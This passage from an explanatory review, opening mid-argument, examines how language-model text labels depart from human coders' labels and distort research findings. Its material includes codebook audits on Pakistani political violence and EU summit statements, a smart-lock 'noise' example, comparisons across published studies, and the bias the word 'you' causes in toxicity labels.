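The third step has four possible outcomes. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made an error. If the rule supports the model's label, or if coders labelled similar texts inconsistently, the reference labels are at fault. If the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory and clearer wording would resolve the case, the codebook is at fault. The remaining cases need subject experts to decide on a new rule for what the category should include.

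### Political violence in Pakistan

Tai and Li first applied the audit to BFRS, using Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. In the development sample of 573 reports, the category "other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404. The model correctly labelled only 42% of the reports in that category and mislabelled 30% as assassinations.

The codebook's definitions made this mistake easy to make. The entry for "other" mainly described it as a category for events that fit nowhere else. Coders were also supposed to choose "assassination" when "a body is found with bullet wounds", even if nothing indicated that anyone had targeted the victim. The researchers rewrote the entry for "other" to state when it applies, and limited "assassination" in such cases to reports indicating that someone had deliberately singled out the victim.

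On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.487 after the first change and to 0.535 after the second. F1 for "riot" rose from 0.725 to 0.771, even though its own entry stayed the same. The new entry for "other" may explain this, because it includes a note that a clash between groups is a riot even when it isn't political. Macro F1 hardly changed. Some categories got worse, and recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%.

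That category had also stood out in the first step, because the model missed more than half of its cases. When the researchers read some of them, they found nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts or houses. Coders had labelled some as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on militants. The model labelled six such reports as attacks on militants, so three of these answers counted as errors. Tai and Li attributed the problem to the reference labels and did not change the entry. Halterman and Keith had also checked small samples from three datasets and considered 4% to 10% of the labels wrong.

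The results of the anonymous-name test varied by category. Averaged over all 12 categories, real names raised F1 by only 0.03. The gain was 0.17 for "other", though some of that may come from broken references, since the original entry lists several other categories by name. For "riot", the real name lowered F1 from 0.804 to 0.667. The codebook counts a violent clash between two sizeable groups as a riot, and the model may have applied a narrower definition. After the revisions, which spelled out that point, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.764 with the name and 0.776 without it. The sample contained only 50 riots, so the exact figures are uncertain.

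Fine-tuning did not solve the problem with "other". On the same 573 reports, the model that Halterman and Keith fine-tuned had a higher weighted F1 than Llama with the revised codebook (0.784 against 0.748), but it scored only 0.232 on "other", against Llama's 0.569.

### Credit after EU summits

The second application used the credit-claiming codebook, which has four categories for leaders' statements: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. Llama overused the last category, "descriptive". In the development sample, its recall for that category was 82%, but its precision was only 59%.

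One rule listed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, which conflicted with another rule that allowed leaders to claim credit for future actions. Tai and Li added a condition that a "must" or "should" statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On 321 held-out statements, F1 for credit-sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653. No other single category changed by clearly more than chance would explain. F1 for "descriptive" fell slightly because the model missed more of the statements that belonged there.

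The researchers then gave the same texts and revisions to Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. The table shows F1 on the held-out texts before and after the revisions based on Llama's errors.

| Category | Llama before | Llama after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pakistan:** other | 0.429 | 0.535 | 0.456 | 0.509 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.685 | 0.688 |
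| Macro F1, 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| **EU summits:** credit-claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.750 |
| Credit-sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 | 0.607 | 0.601 |
| Blame-shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.642 |
| Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 | 0.641 | 0.625 |
| Macro F1, 4 categories | 0.651 | 0.679 | 0.658 | 0.654 |

The Pakistan revisions helped both models, which had previously made many of the same mistakes. Of the 50 "other" reports in the development sample, Gemma had labelled nine as assassinations, and Llama had given all nine the same label. Similar training data could explain such agreement, but so could a faulty codebook, and this codebook's wording was visibly faulty.

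The EU revision did little for Gemma, whose main difficulty was a tendency to treat jointly claimed credit as a leader's claim for their own side. A further revision aimed at that error raised Gemma's F1 for credit-sharing from 0.601 to 0.645, but lowered Llama's from 0.653 to 0.624 and Llama's macro F1 from 0.679 to 0.644. Different models can classify text differently when a codebook leaves a judgement open, so a firm that changes models should test its codebook again.

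A successful revision doesn't prove that the original wording was at fault. A more emphatic instruction can also override an association that the model shouldn't have used even under the original wording, much as the reminder about namesakes stopped Luna from using what it had learned about celebrities. The researchers attributed the errors to the wording based on their own judgement of a handful of texts. A higher F1 means only that the model agrees more often with the existing human labels. Tai and Li note that having people apply both versions of the codebook would be a stronger test.

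### Attributing the smart-lock label

The rental firm can use the same four outcomes. Under its codebook, the label "noise" applies whenever the guest mentions being disturbed by sound. The cases in this table are invented.

| Source of the problem | Case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The guest only praises the lock's security. The model adds "noise" and the human coder doesn't. | Change the model or how the prompt presents the rule. |
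| Reference label | For the same review, the coder ticks "noise" and the model doesn't. | Correct the human label. |
| Codebook | The model adds "noise", and a leftover line in the codebook tells coders to include "noise monitors and other smart devices". | Delete the conflicting line. |
| Undecided question | A guest writes, "We could hear the lock from the bedroom." The coder and the model disagree about whether that is a disturbance. | Decide whether a sound counts if the guest doesn't complain about it. |

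The original smart-lock example belongs in the first row if the firm put the definition in the prompt, because the definition is clear and the guest doesn't mention sound. If the prompt gave only the word "noise", the model had no written definition to follow. "Noise" would still be a poor label for the message, but the firm should add the definition before blaming the model.

The audit could easily miss this error. In the earlier invented table, the model gave "noise" to 30% of the 200 reviews that mention a smart lock. If coders would have given it to 6%, about 48 of the 10,000 reviews have this wrong label. A random development sample of 500 would contain two or three of them, too few to show a pattern. The audit also starts from disagreements, so it misses errors that the coders share with the model. Minimal pairs are better suited to testing a suspected link between a category and one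 word.

Replacing "noise" with an anonymous code, as suggested earlier, would help narrow down the cause. If the unsupported labels remain, the firm should check its codebook for a line like the one in the third row.

### Bias that a better model can't remove

A model can apply a codebook perfectly and still produce misleading results if the codebook defines the wrong thing. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith divide labelling errors into operationalisation errors, which come from misapplying a definition, and conceptualisation errors, which come from a definition that leaves out something important.

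Halterman and Keith compared four established codebooks for protests. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, online protests and hunger strikes. CAMEO counts riots and hunger strikes as types of protest. None of these definitions is wrong, because each project has its own purpose. The danger is that an analyst asks a model to find "protests" without choosing a definition. They give published examples of this problem, including an earlier study they wrote with others, which asked a model whether police had failed to "intervene" without defining the word.

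Their main example is a researcher who wants to know how peaceful protests affect the vote against a government. Suppose peaceful protests change that vote by β₁ on average and violent ones by β₂, compared with places where nothing happened. If the codebook doesn't exclude violence and a share *s* of the labelled events is violent, a simple comparison will estimate

$$(1 - s)\,\beta_1 + s\,\beta_2$$

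instead of β₁. With invented numbers, let peaceful protests raise the vote by 1 percentage point and violent ones lower it by 9. If a fifth of the events are violent, the estimate is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point, so peaceful protest appears to do the opposite of what it really does. A better model would reproduce these labels more exactly, and the researcher would become more certain of the wrong answer.

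Halterman and Keith ran a simulation with 10,000 model labels and 1,000 expert labels, repeated 250 times. Peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent ones a strong negative effect. They used the expert labels to statistically correct the estimates from the model labels. When the codebook excluded violence, the corrected estimates were right on average, and more accurate models made them more precise. When the codebook didn't address violence, the corrected estimates were biased no matter how accurate the model was, because the experts had followed the same incomplete codebook.

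The result follows from how the simulation was set up, and the simulation used generated numbers instead of real texts, so it can't show how often incomplete codebooks distort actual research. The argument also assumes that each text has one right label once the codebook is complete, which many people would dispute for categories like hate speech.

No codebook can cover every case, so Halterman and Keith suggest two practical standards. A codebook should address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts who apply it independently should agree almost perfectly. The published EU codebook falls well short of the second standard, with an agreement score of about 0.43.

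The rental firm could make this kind of mistake too. Suppose it wants to know which flats need soundproofing and counts the reviews labelled "noise". Its definition includes any disturbing sound, so "the lock beeped all night" counts. Flats with smart locks could have more noise complaints than other flats even if every label followed the definition. To an analyst, this would look like bias from a model that associates locks with noise, but switching to a better model wouldn't change it. The firm would need separate categories for sounds that come through the walls and sounds made by its own devices.

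## How often model labels depart from human labels

Many studies compare a model's labels with those of human coders. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to disagreement about most labels. These figures don't measure how often spurious associations cause wrong labels, because they also include disagreements that come from missed labels, coders' oversights, random error and questions the codebook leaves open.

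The most useful figure is the share of the model's labels that the coders didn't give, which is one minus precision. This is a rough upper limit on the share of its labels that are unsupported, unless the coders made the same unsupported inferences as the model.

### Hotel reviews

The closest study to the rental firm's task comes from Voutsa, Tsapatsoulis and Djouvas (2025), in *Biased by Design?*. They used 23,114 sentences from reviews of 42 hotels in four European capitals. Three versions of ChatGPT judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral, and chose from 21 topics, including noise, or "none". The researchers compared these labels with a human expert's, using Cohen's kappa:

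$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

When research assistants gave ChatGPT-3.5 the sentences one at a time, kappa between the model and the expert was 0.86 for the "noise" label. If each gave this label to 5% of the sentences, a figure assumed for illustration, they would disagree on about 1.3% of all sentences, or about 307. Only the model would have given the label in half of these cases, which is about 13% of its 1,156 "noise" labels. The share of its labels that the sentences don't support would probably be smaller than 13%, because the expert may have overlooked some remarks about noise.

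ChatGPT-4, which received all the sentences in one file, agreed with the expert almost perfectly about Wi-Fi and breakfast (0.97 for both), but much less about comfort (0.59) and facilities (0.18). When the researchers later gave ChatGPT-3.5 the sentences in a file too, its agreement with the expert on negative sentiment was only 0.20, compared with 0.88 when it received them one at a time.

Voutsa and colleagues suggest that the instructions have less influence when a model has thousands of sentences to process. ChatGPT may instead have written a short program to search the file for keywords, as it wrote code to examine the duplicated survey answers in the placebo test. That would explain why agreement stayed high for parking and Wi-Fi, which guests usually mention by name, and why all three versions agreed perfectly on 199 artificial review sentences. If ChatGPT did search by keyword, the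 results from whole files provide little evidence of how a language model reads a review.

### Reviews of connected devices

Protick and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo before they fine-tuned it. They used 490 reviews, half of which raised a security or privacy concern. The untuned model found 96.0% of the reviews that raised a concern, but only 83.4% of the reviews it flagged raised one. It must therefore have flagged roughly 19% of the reviews that raised no concern. After fine-tuning on 1,964 labelled reviews, the model found 98.0% of the reviews that raised a concern, and 97.6% of the reviews it flagged raised one, so it flagged only about 2.4% of those that did not.

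If the untuned model made errors at the same rate on unfiltered reviews, where concerns are much rarer, only about a fifth of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because about half of the harmless reviews in the labelled collection came from an earlier project that selected reviews by keyword, and these were probably harder to classify than ordinary ones.

The fine-tuned model did raise fewer false alarms on ordinary reviews. In a random sample of 300, it flagged nine, seven of them correctly, and missed one of the eight real concerns. Its precision for concerns was 78%. The 88.7% given earlier is the average of this figure and the model's precision for harmless reviews, which is nearly perfect. With only nine flags, the true precision for concerns could be from about 45% to 94%.

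The false alarms could well include unsupported labels. People who review a security camera use words like "security" and "watching" even when they have no concerns, and these words often appear in texts about privacy. But Protick and colleagues didn't sort the false alarms by cause. The improvement after fine-tuning doesn't show the cause either, because labelled examples can correct either a spurious association or a misunderstanding of what counts as a concern.

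### Tenants' posts and a real smart lock

The smart-lock review is invented, but GPT-4 made a very similar mistake with a real text. In *Evaluating Tenant-Landlord Tensions Using Generative AI on Online Tenant Forums*, Chen, Ren and Thomas (2024) used the model to sort 4,303 posts from a Reddit forum for tenants. One tenant complained that a large landlord company wanted to replace the physical locks with "smart tech", and preferred the security of keys. GPT-4 labelled the post a noise complaint, although the tenant hadn't mentioned noise. Its explanation, which the researchers requested, was that noise from the new system "could be discomforting".

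Chen and colleagues present this as an example of errors that reflect biases in the training data. They may be right. The model's explanation does connect smart devices with noise, although a model's stated reason is weak evidence of the real one. The prompt could also have caused the error. It listed 14 topics, required the model to choose one to three of them, and had no "none" option. None of the topics was about locks or security. The researchers thought "landlord harassment" was the right answer, but that also fits poorly for a company that wants to change the locks. "Noise complaint" was also the only topic with the word "complaint" in its name, and the tenant was complaining. Running the post again with a "none" option and a different name for the noise category would help separate these explanations.

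GPT-4 made a seemingly similar error with a post by a woman who said her husband hadn't added her to the lease of their new flat. It labelled the post a fee dispute, apparently because the post mentioned signing a lease. The researchers had labelled it "personal circumstances", but the closest topic in the prompt was a decrease in personal income.

Chen and colleagues describe such errors without counting them, and their main score doesn't measure how common they are. Two reviewers gave each of 206 posts a single topic. The researchers counted GPT-4's answer as correct if any of its topics, up to three, matched the reviewers' topic. By this measure, called recall at 3, GPT-4 was right 86.7% of the time.

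Suppose a tenant writes only that the landlord won't return a deposit, and the reviewers label the post "deposit dispute". One model answers "deposit dispute", and another answers "deposit dispute, noise complaint, pet issues". Both answers count as correct, although the second includes two labels with no basis in the post. If GPT-4 gave three topics for every post, it assigned 618 labels, of which about 179 matched the reviewers' choice. The other 439, or 71%, could range from reasonable secondary topics to labels with no basis in the posts, and the score would be the same.

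The score for the first topic, 69.1%, is more informative because the researchers used only that topic in most of their analysis. It means that at most 31% of main topics were unsupported. Many of the errors were probably near misses, since the model often confused landlord harassment with eviction, and interior decoration with utility problems. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other at first, with a kappa of 0.72.

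GPT-4's labels agreed across runs more than the reviewers' labels agreed with each other. Its kappa over three runs was 0.91, even with the randomness setting at its default of 1. Most of its errors must therefore have recurred from run to run, so few were random, and a majority vote across runs would have corrected few of them.

### Wrong labels sorted by type

In a few studies, people read a model's wrong labels and sort them, which gives a better idea of how many are unsupported. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) did this for 360 labels that GPT-4o had assigned to emails. The emails were discussions among members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, about whether new projects had succeeded. The labels covered six themes, such as the health of a project's community and its mentors' involvement.

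One of the researchers checked 60 labels for each theme and rejected between 8% and 53% of them, depending on the theme, with an average of about 28%. In earlier tests on a small set of emails chosen to contain many examples of the themes, the model had looked much better, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00.

The wrong labels were of two kinds. In the more common kind, the model broke the written definition. For example, it applied the label for mentor involvement when someone merely mentioned being a mentor, although the codebook required a judgement about the mentoring. In the other kind, the model applied a label when people were debating whether a criterion should count, without applying it to the project. The emails in both kinds usually contained something related to the theme, so these errors are more like labelling a review "noise" when it mentions a quiet street than when it only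 praises a lock. They may still come from word associations, since a model that labels every mention of a mentor as mentor involvement is relying on the word instead of the rule.

Dunivin and colleagues then had GPT-4o review its labels for the four themes it had labelled worst, with instructions describing the two kinds of error. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor involvement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for a project's technical and market importance. For mentor involvement, GPT-4o removed 84% of the labels the researcher had rejected, but about a fifth of the labels it removed were correct. A model can therefore identify many of its own errors when the prompt describes the kinds of error to look for.

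Simmering and Huoviala (2023), in *Large Language Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had models copy out the features mentioned in restaurant and laptop reviews and judge the reviewer's opinion of each one. GPT-3.5 gave 676 wrong answers, but only 34 of them named a feature that wasn't in the text. GPT-4 gave 752 wrong answers, and nine of them did so. These were 1.6% of all GPT-3.5's answers and 0.4% of GPT-4's.

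Some of those answers were still reasonable. For the sentence "It is extremely fast and never lags", a model listed "speed" and "performance", which the text clearly implies. Most of the other errors broke rules specific to the test, such as a ban on listing adjectives. But copying words from a text leaves less room for invention than choosing from a list of categories, so these low rates may not apply to the rental firm's task.

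Human coders are responsible for some of the apparent model errors. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) examined labels that a model seemed to have wrongly added, and attributed 66% of them in one dataset and 96% in another to coders who had departed from the written definitions. Poor reference labels can also hide spurious correlations, as *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) found for ratings of classroom teaching.

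These studies and the small check of biomedical labels described earlier suggest that associations with single words cause a minority of the disagreements between model and human labels. But none of them tested for such associations directly, and an association could also cause errors that look like a misread definition.

### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

The best-known warning about model labels is *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023). The researchers studied interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and Bangladeshis living nearby, talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled each answer in 789 of the 2,407 interviews, and the researchers compared those labels with labels from models on 19 themes, such as religious aspirations or a low budget for education.

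The researchers tested the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Every prompt included a definition, four worked examples and the option "Not Applicable". ChatGPT did best, with an average F1 of 0.414, but small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels averaged 0.542. For a single theme, an F1 of 0.414 would mean nearly three errors (added or missed labels) for each correct label.

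The models assigned most of the themes too often. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, whereas ChatGPT found them about three times as often. The researchers also used regression to test whether errors were related to the speaker's refugee status, sex, education, income and other characteristics. They found strong evidence of a relationship for many of the 19 themes with the language models, but for only one with the small classifiers.

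Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models brought "pre-conceptions" from their training data to the task. This would fit the theory that models fill gaps in a text with what usually accompanies it, since few texts in a pretraining corpus are about Rohingya parents. They didn't test that explanation, and there are others. Most themes were rare in the interviews, but two of the four examples in the prompt for religious aspirations had the label, which may have made it seem more common than it was. Refugees and their neighbours also talk about their children's future in different terms, so if a model misreads one subject for any reason, its errors will affect one group more than the other.

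ChatGPT had an F1 of 0.414 on one theme. If all its errors there were labels that the human coders had not assigned, about three quarters of the labels it assigned would be wrong. This is a very loose upper limit on the share of unsupported labels, and it applies to models that are long obsolete.

### Results with newer models

Newer models do much better when measured against human coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, using 100 texts for each. They compared 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three human coders, the researchers themselves. The humans and the models followed the same codebooks, and the humans didn't discuss difficult cases.

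Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, though agreement varied greatly between tasks. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed more with each other, their average Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and adjusts for chance, was 0.61, and these models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the coders averaged only 0.28 and the same models between 0.29 and 0.44.

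Most disagreements were over the same difficult texts. Nakamura and colleagues called a text clear if two of the coders agreed on it, then compared the models with the third coder. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of the others. On the tasks with lower agreement, the figures were 81% and 65%.

Unsupported labels like the smart-lock one should mostly occur in the clear texts, because careful coders would agree that the guest doesn't mention noise. The models' answers differed from the third coder's on 11% to 19% of those texts. This is an upper limit for both added and missed labels, and it includes the third coder's own mistakes and the weaker results of Mistral 7B. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are. The coders weren't trained for the tasks, and trained coders would probably have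 agreed more. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to help write the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

Nakamura and colleagues propose that people mainly review the texts on which models disagree, because disagreement is a sign of ambiguity. That is an efficient way to find gaps in a codebook, but like other checks based on disagreement, it would miss a spurious association that all the models share.

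The study also doesn't report whether models assign categories too often, which was the main problem in the refugee interviews. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) does report this for three models, including Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, which labelled statements from software developers. Agreement with human coders was modest, with kappas between 0.33 and 0.44. The models assigned "Sharing Negative Feedback" up to 5.25 times as often as the coders did. At that rate, at least 81% of the labels in the category must have gone to statements that the coders didn't label that way.

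Most of these labels may have at least some support in the text. The models used "Expressing Concerns" too rarely and put many statements that belonged there under negative feedback, a closely related category. They seem to have classified ambiguous remarks as criticism, perhaps because the categories overlap.

### Invented and surplus categories

A model has many more chances to add a category to a text when the list of categories is long. In *Order from Chaos*, Kamen (2025) gave ten models 8,660 expert-labelled texts from news collections. The models included Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and two open models from OpenAI. They had to choose from 690 categories used in online advertising, or answer "None".

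Kamen defines two measures besides precision and recall. If *L* is the set of categories that the model gives a text, *E* is the expert's set and *T* is the permitted list, then

$$\text{hallucination ratio} = \frac{\text{number of categories in } L \text{ but not in } T}{\text{number in } L}, \qquad \text{inflation ratio} = \frac{\text{number in } L}{\text{number in } E}.$$

One measure is how often a model invents a category name, and the other is how many categories it assigns for each one the expert assigned. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 5.9% of the categories were invented. The models averaged 5.0 to 10.5 categories per text, about 1.3 to 2.6 times the experts' average of 4.01.

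Neither ratio measures whether the text supports a label. Suppose the correct label for the smart-lock review is "security". A model that answers "noise" gets a perfect hallucination ratio of 0% and a perfect inflation ratio of 1, because "noise" is on the list and the number of labels is right. A model that answers "security, home technology" gets a hallucination ratio of 50% because "home technology" is not on the list, even though it describes the review quite well.

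Precision ranged from 33% to 47%, so the experts had not chosen 53% to 67% of the categories the models assigned. This is an upper limit on the models' error rate, because many of those categories were probably defensible. An expert who picks four of 690 categories will leave out others that fit. The list is also a hierarchy, and a model may have added a broad category as well as the narrower one inside it.

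Some of Kamen's figures also call for caution. He defines accuracy as the number of correct categories divided by the number that the model, the expert or both assigned. Accuracy defined this way can't be higher than precision, yet the accuracy he reports is higher for all ten models. His counts of assigned categories don't depend on this calculation, so they are better evidence that the models assigned too many categories.

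### Safety training and neutral labels

Some systematic errors may come from safety training rather than the pretraining corpus. Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive or partisan answers, which could make a model less likely to label a text as taking sides. *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) examined this idea using posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-3.5 had labelled most of the posts neutral in an earlier study, whereas human experts considered most of them pro-Russian.

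Four open models, Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B, received the same posts and prompt. In separate tests with prompts designed to bring out stereotypes, Llama had been the most cautious, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four labelled most of the posts neutral, and they ranked in the same order by how often they used that label, from Llama the most to Falcon the least.

With four models, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24. But the differences in labelling were small, even though Falcon was far less cautious than Llama in the other tests. The models also differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways.

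The codebook could also explain part of the gap. The prompt defined neutral posts as ones that give factual updates without assigning blame. Under that definition, a post reporting that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy could well be neutral, but the experts labelled it pro-Russian. They may have been judging the post's purpose, which isn't always clear from the words. The models also departed from the experts with labels other than neutral. Mistral and Falcon labelled a story about a British man who left his family for a Ukrainian refugee "pro-Ukraine", although the experts thought its purpose was to stigmatise refugees. That looks more like an association with the word "Ukrainian" than caution.

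Results from reviews are mixed. Voutsa and colleagues found that ChatGPT used the neutral label much more often than their expert, who gave it to only 3% of the hotel sentences. But ChatGPT-3.5 agreed closely with the expert about positive and negative sentences when it received them one at a time. Its safety training was presumably the same in both cases, so that alone can't explain the difference. By contrast, Simmering and Huoviala found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the neutral label too rarely for restaurants and laptops.

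Safety training is also an unlikely cause of the smart-lock error, because training a model not to take sides would make it miss labels, not add one about noise. Safety training is a more plausible alternative explanation for errors on subjects such as politics, religion and race, where developers have tried to change how models respond.

### The rates side by side

The figures below can't be averaged or ranked because the tasks and measures differ so much. Higher kappa values mean closer agreement. The other rows give rates of disagreement or error, not of spurious association.

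| Study | Model | Task | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voutsa and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5, one sentence at a time | Noise in hotel reviews | Kappa with an expert | 0.86 |
| Protick and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, untuned | Security and privacy concerns, balanced set | Flags that were wrong | 16.6% |
| Protick and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | Same | Flags that were wrong | 2.4% |
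| Protick and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | Same, random sample | Flags that were wrong | 2 of 9 |
| Simmering and Huoviala | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | Features of restaurants and laptops | Answers naming a feature not in the text | 1.6%; 0.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | Main topic of tenants' posts | First topic differs from reviewers' | 31% |
| Dunivin and colleagues | GPT-4o | Six themes in emails | Assigned labels that a researcher rejected | 8% to 53% |
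| Ashwin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 19 themes in interviews | Wrong decisions per theme, on average | 9.1% |
| Kamen | Ten models | 690 advertising categories | Assigned categories that experts didn't give | 53% to 67% |
| Kamen | Ten models | Same | Assigned categories not on the list | 0.7% to 5.9% |
| *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* | Three models | Developers' statements | Kappa with human coders | 0.33 to 0.44 |
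| Nakamura and colleagues | 13 models | 14 tasks in political science, clear texts | Answers that differ from a third coder's | 11% to 19% |

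## What the errors do to research findings and later models

How much a model's errors distort a study depends on which texts it mislabels, so its error rate doesn't measure the distortion. Twenty wrong labels scattered over a collection may hardly change a conclusion, but twenty on one kind of text can reverse it.

### Twenty wrong labels

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reviews concern noise and 100 others mention a smart lock. The model finds 45 of the 50, wrongly adds "noise" to 20 of the 100, and makes no other mistakes. Its precision is 45 out of 65, or 69%. The firm would estimate from the model's labels that 6.5% of reviews concern noise, when the true figure is 5%. Many firms could accept that error, and the model labels 97.5% of the reviews correctly.

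The errors mislead the firm when it compares reviews that mention a smart lock with those that don't. None of the smart-lock reviews is about noise, but 20% of them have the noise label, compared with 5% of the rest. The gap is nearly six standard errors, so the firm would confidently conclude that smart locks are associated with noise complaints, and labelling more reviews would make it more confident.

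The table compares this model with two that make random errors. One misses five noise reviews and adds 20 false labels, as this model does, but spreads the false labels evenly over all 950 reviews that don't concern noise. The other adds 95 false labels in the same way, which lowers its precision to 32%.

| Share labelled "noise" | Truth | 25 errors, 20 on smart-lock reviews | 25 random errors | 100 random errors |
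|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-lock reviews | 0% | 20% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Other reviews | 5.6% | 5% | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Difference (points) | −5.6 | +15 | −4.9 | −4.4 |

The last model makes four times as many errors but still recovers the direction of the effect and most of its size. The first two models have identical precision and recall, so readers can't tell from those scores which one to trust.

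Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a general version of this. Let *D* be the true difference between two groups of texts, *r* the model's recall, and *f* the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. The difference in the model's labels is then

$$D_{\text{model}} = (r - f)\,D + F + R,$$

where *F* measures how unevenly the false labels fall across the two groups, and *R* does the same for the true cases that the model finds. Random errors leave *F* and *R* at about zero, so they only shrink the difference. In the smart-lock example, the first term is −4.9 points, *F* is +19.9 and *R* is zero, which adds up to +15.

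A standard correction for known error rates divides the measured difference by *r* − *f*. Here it would increase the difference from 15 points to 17, because the method assumes that the errors are random.

Uneven recall can distort a finding as much as uneven false labels. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a drug causes a side effect, and set the true effect at 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was right 93.6% of the time but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients who took the drug and only 1% in the comparison group. Its estimate was 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. A third, right 93.8% of the time, missed more side effects in the comparison group and gave an estimate of 1.43.

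### Toxic comments and the word "you"

Yue and Vance found an error of this kind in current models. They compared model labels with the votes of crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" (or a related form such as "your") as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker flagged 6% of the first group and 10% of the second when the other workers' votes determined which comments were harmless.

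This matters because people write "you" more often when they answer someone. Among harmless comments, a word like "you" appears in 23% of those that open a discussion and 61% of those six or more replies down. The share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the crowd's. A researcher using Haiku would therefore report that online discussions escalate. Uneven false labels account for 90% of this distortion.

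To check that the word "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" in every comment of a smaller sample. This removed 67% of the distortion. In their simplest example, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they".

Some of the other flags are easier to defend. One comment that no crowd worker called toxic reads "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child". Many people would call that an insult, and it is arguably ruder said to someone than about them. But even among comments that nobody rated as toxic or insulting, the share that Haiku flagged rose from 8% to 43% as the number of such words increased.

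Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased the distortion by 0.26 points, and letting the model reason at length added 0.83. The reminder about namesakes worked far better on Luna. Making the models flag only as many comments as the crowd did helped more, leaving a distortion of 0.2 to 0.5 points for six of the seven models tested and one indistinguishable from zero for Gemma 3.

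Agreement scores did not reveal the error in Haiku's trend. With that limit on flags, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but only Gemma got the direction of the trend right. Yue and Vance calculate that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The textbook correction more than doubled Haiku's false trend, to 2.02 points.

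Insults on the web are often addressed to someone, so this association could well come from the pretraining corpus, though these experiments can't confirm it.

### How often conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of how labelling errors affect research. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that two groups of texts differ in how often they have a label, for example that Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. About half compared texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that don't, as in the smart-lock comparison.

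In one study, researchers ran every statistical test twice, once with human labels and once with a model's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half, compared with the 53% expected from labels assigned at random.

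Missed differences were the most common error. When the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. When they showed none, it found one 26.3% of the time. The overall rate gives the two situations equal weight:

$$\frac{31.7 + 4.3 + 26.3}{2} \approx 31\%$$

Even when a model got the direction of the difference right, its estimate of the size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

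Even on some tasks where models labelled text with an F1 above 0.93, the conclusions drawn from those labels were wrong more than half the time. On several tasks, models also did worse than simulated labellers with the same F1 but purely random errors, which suggests that some of the models' mistakes were systematic.

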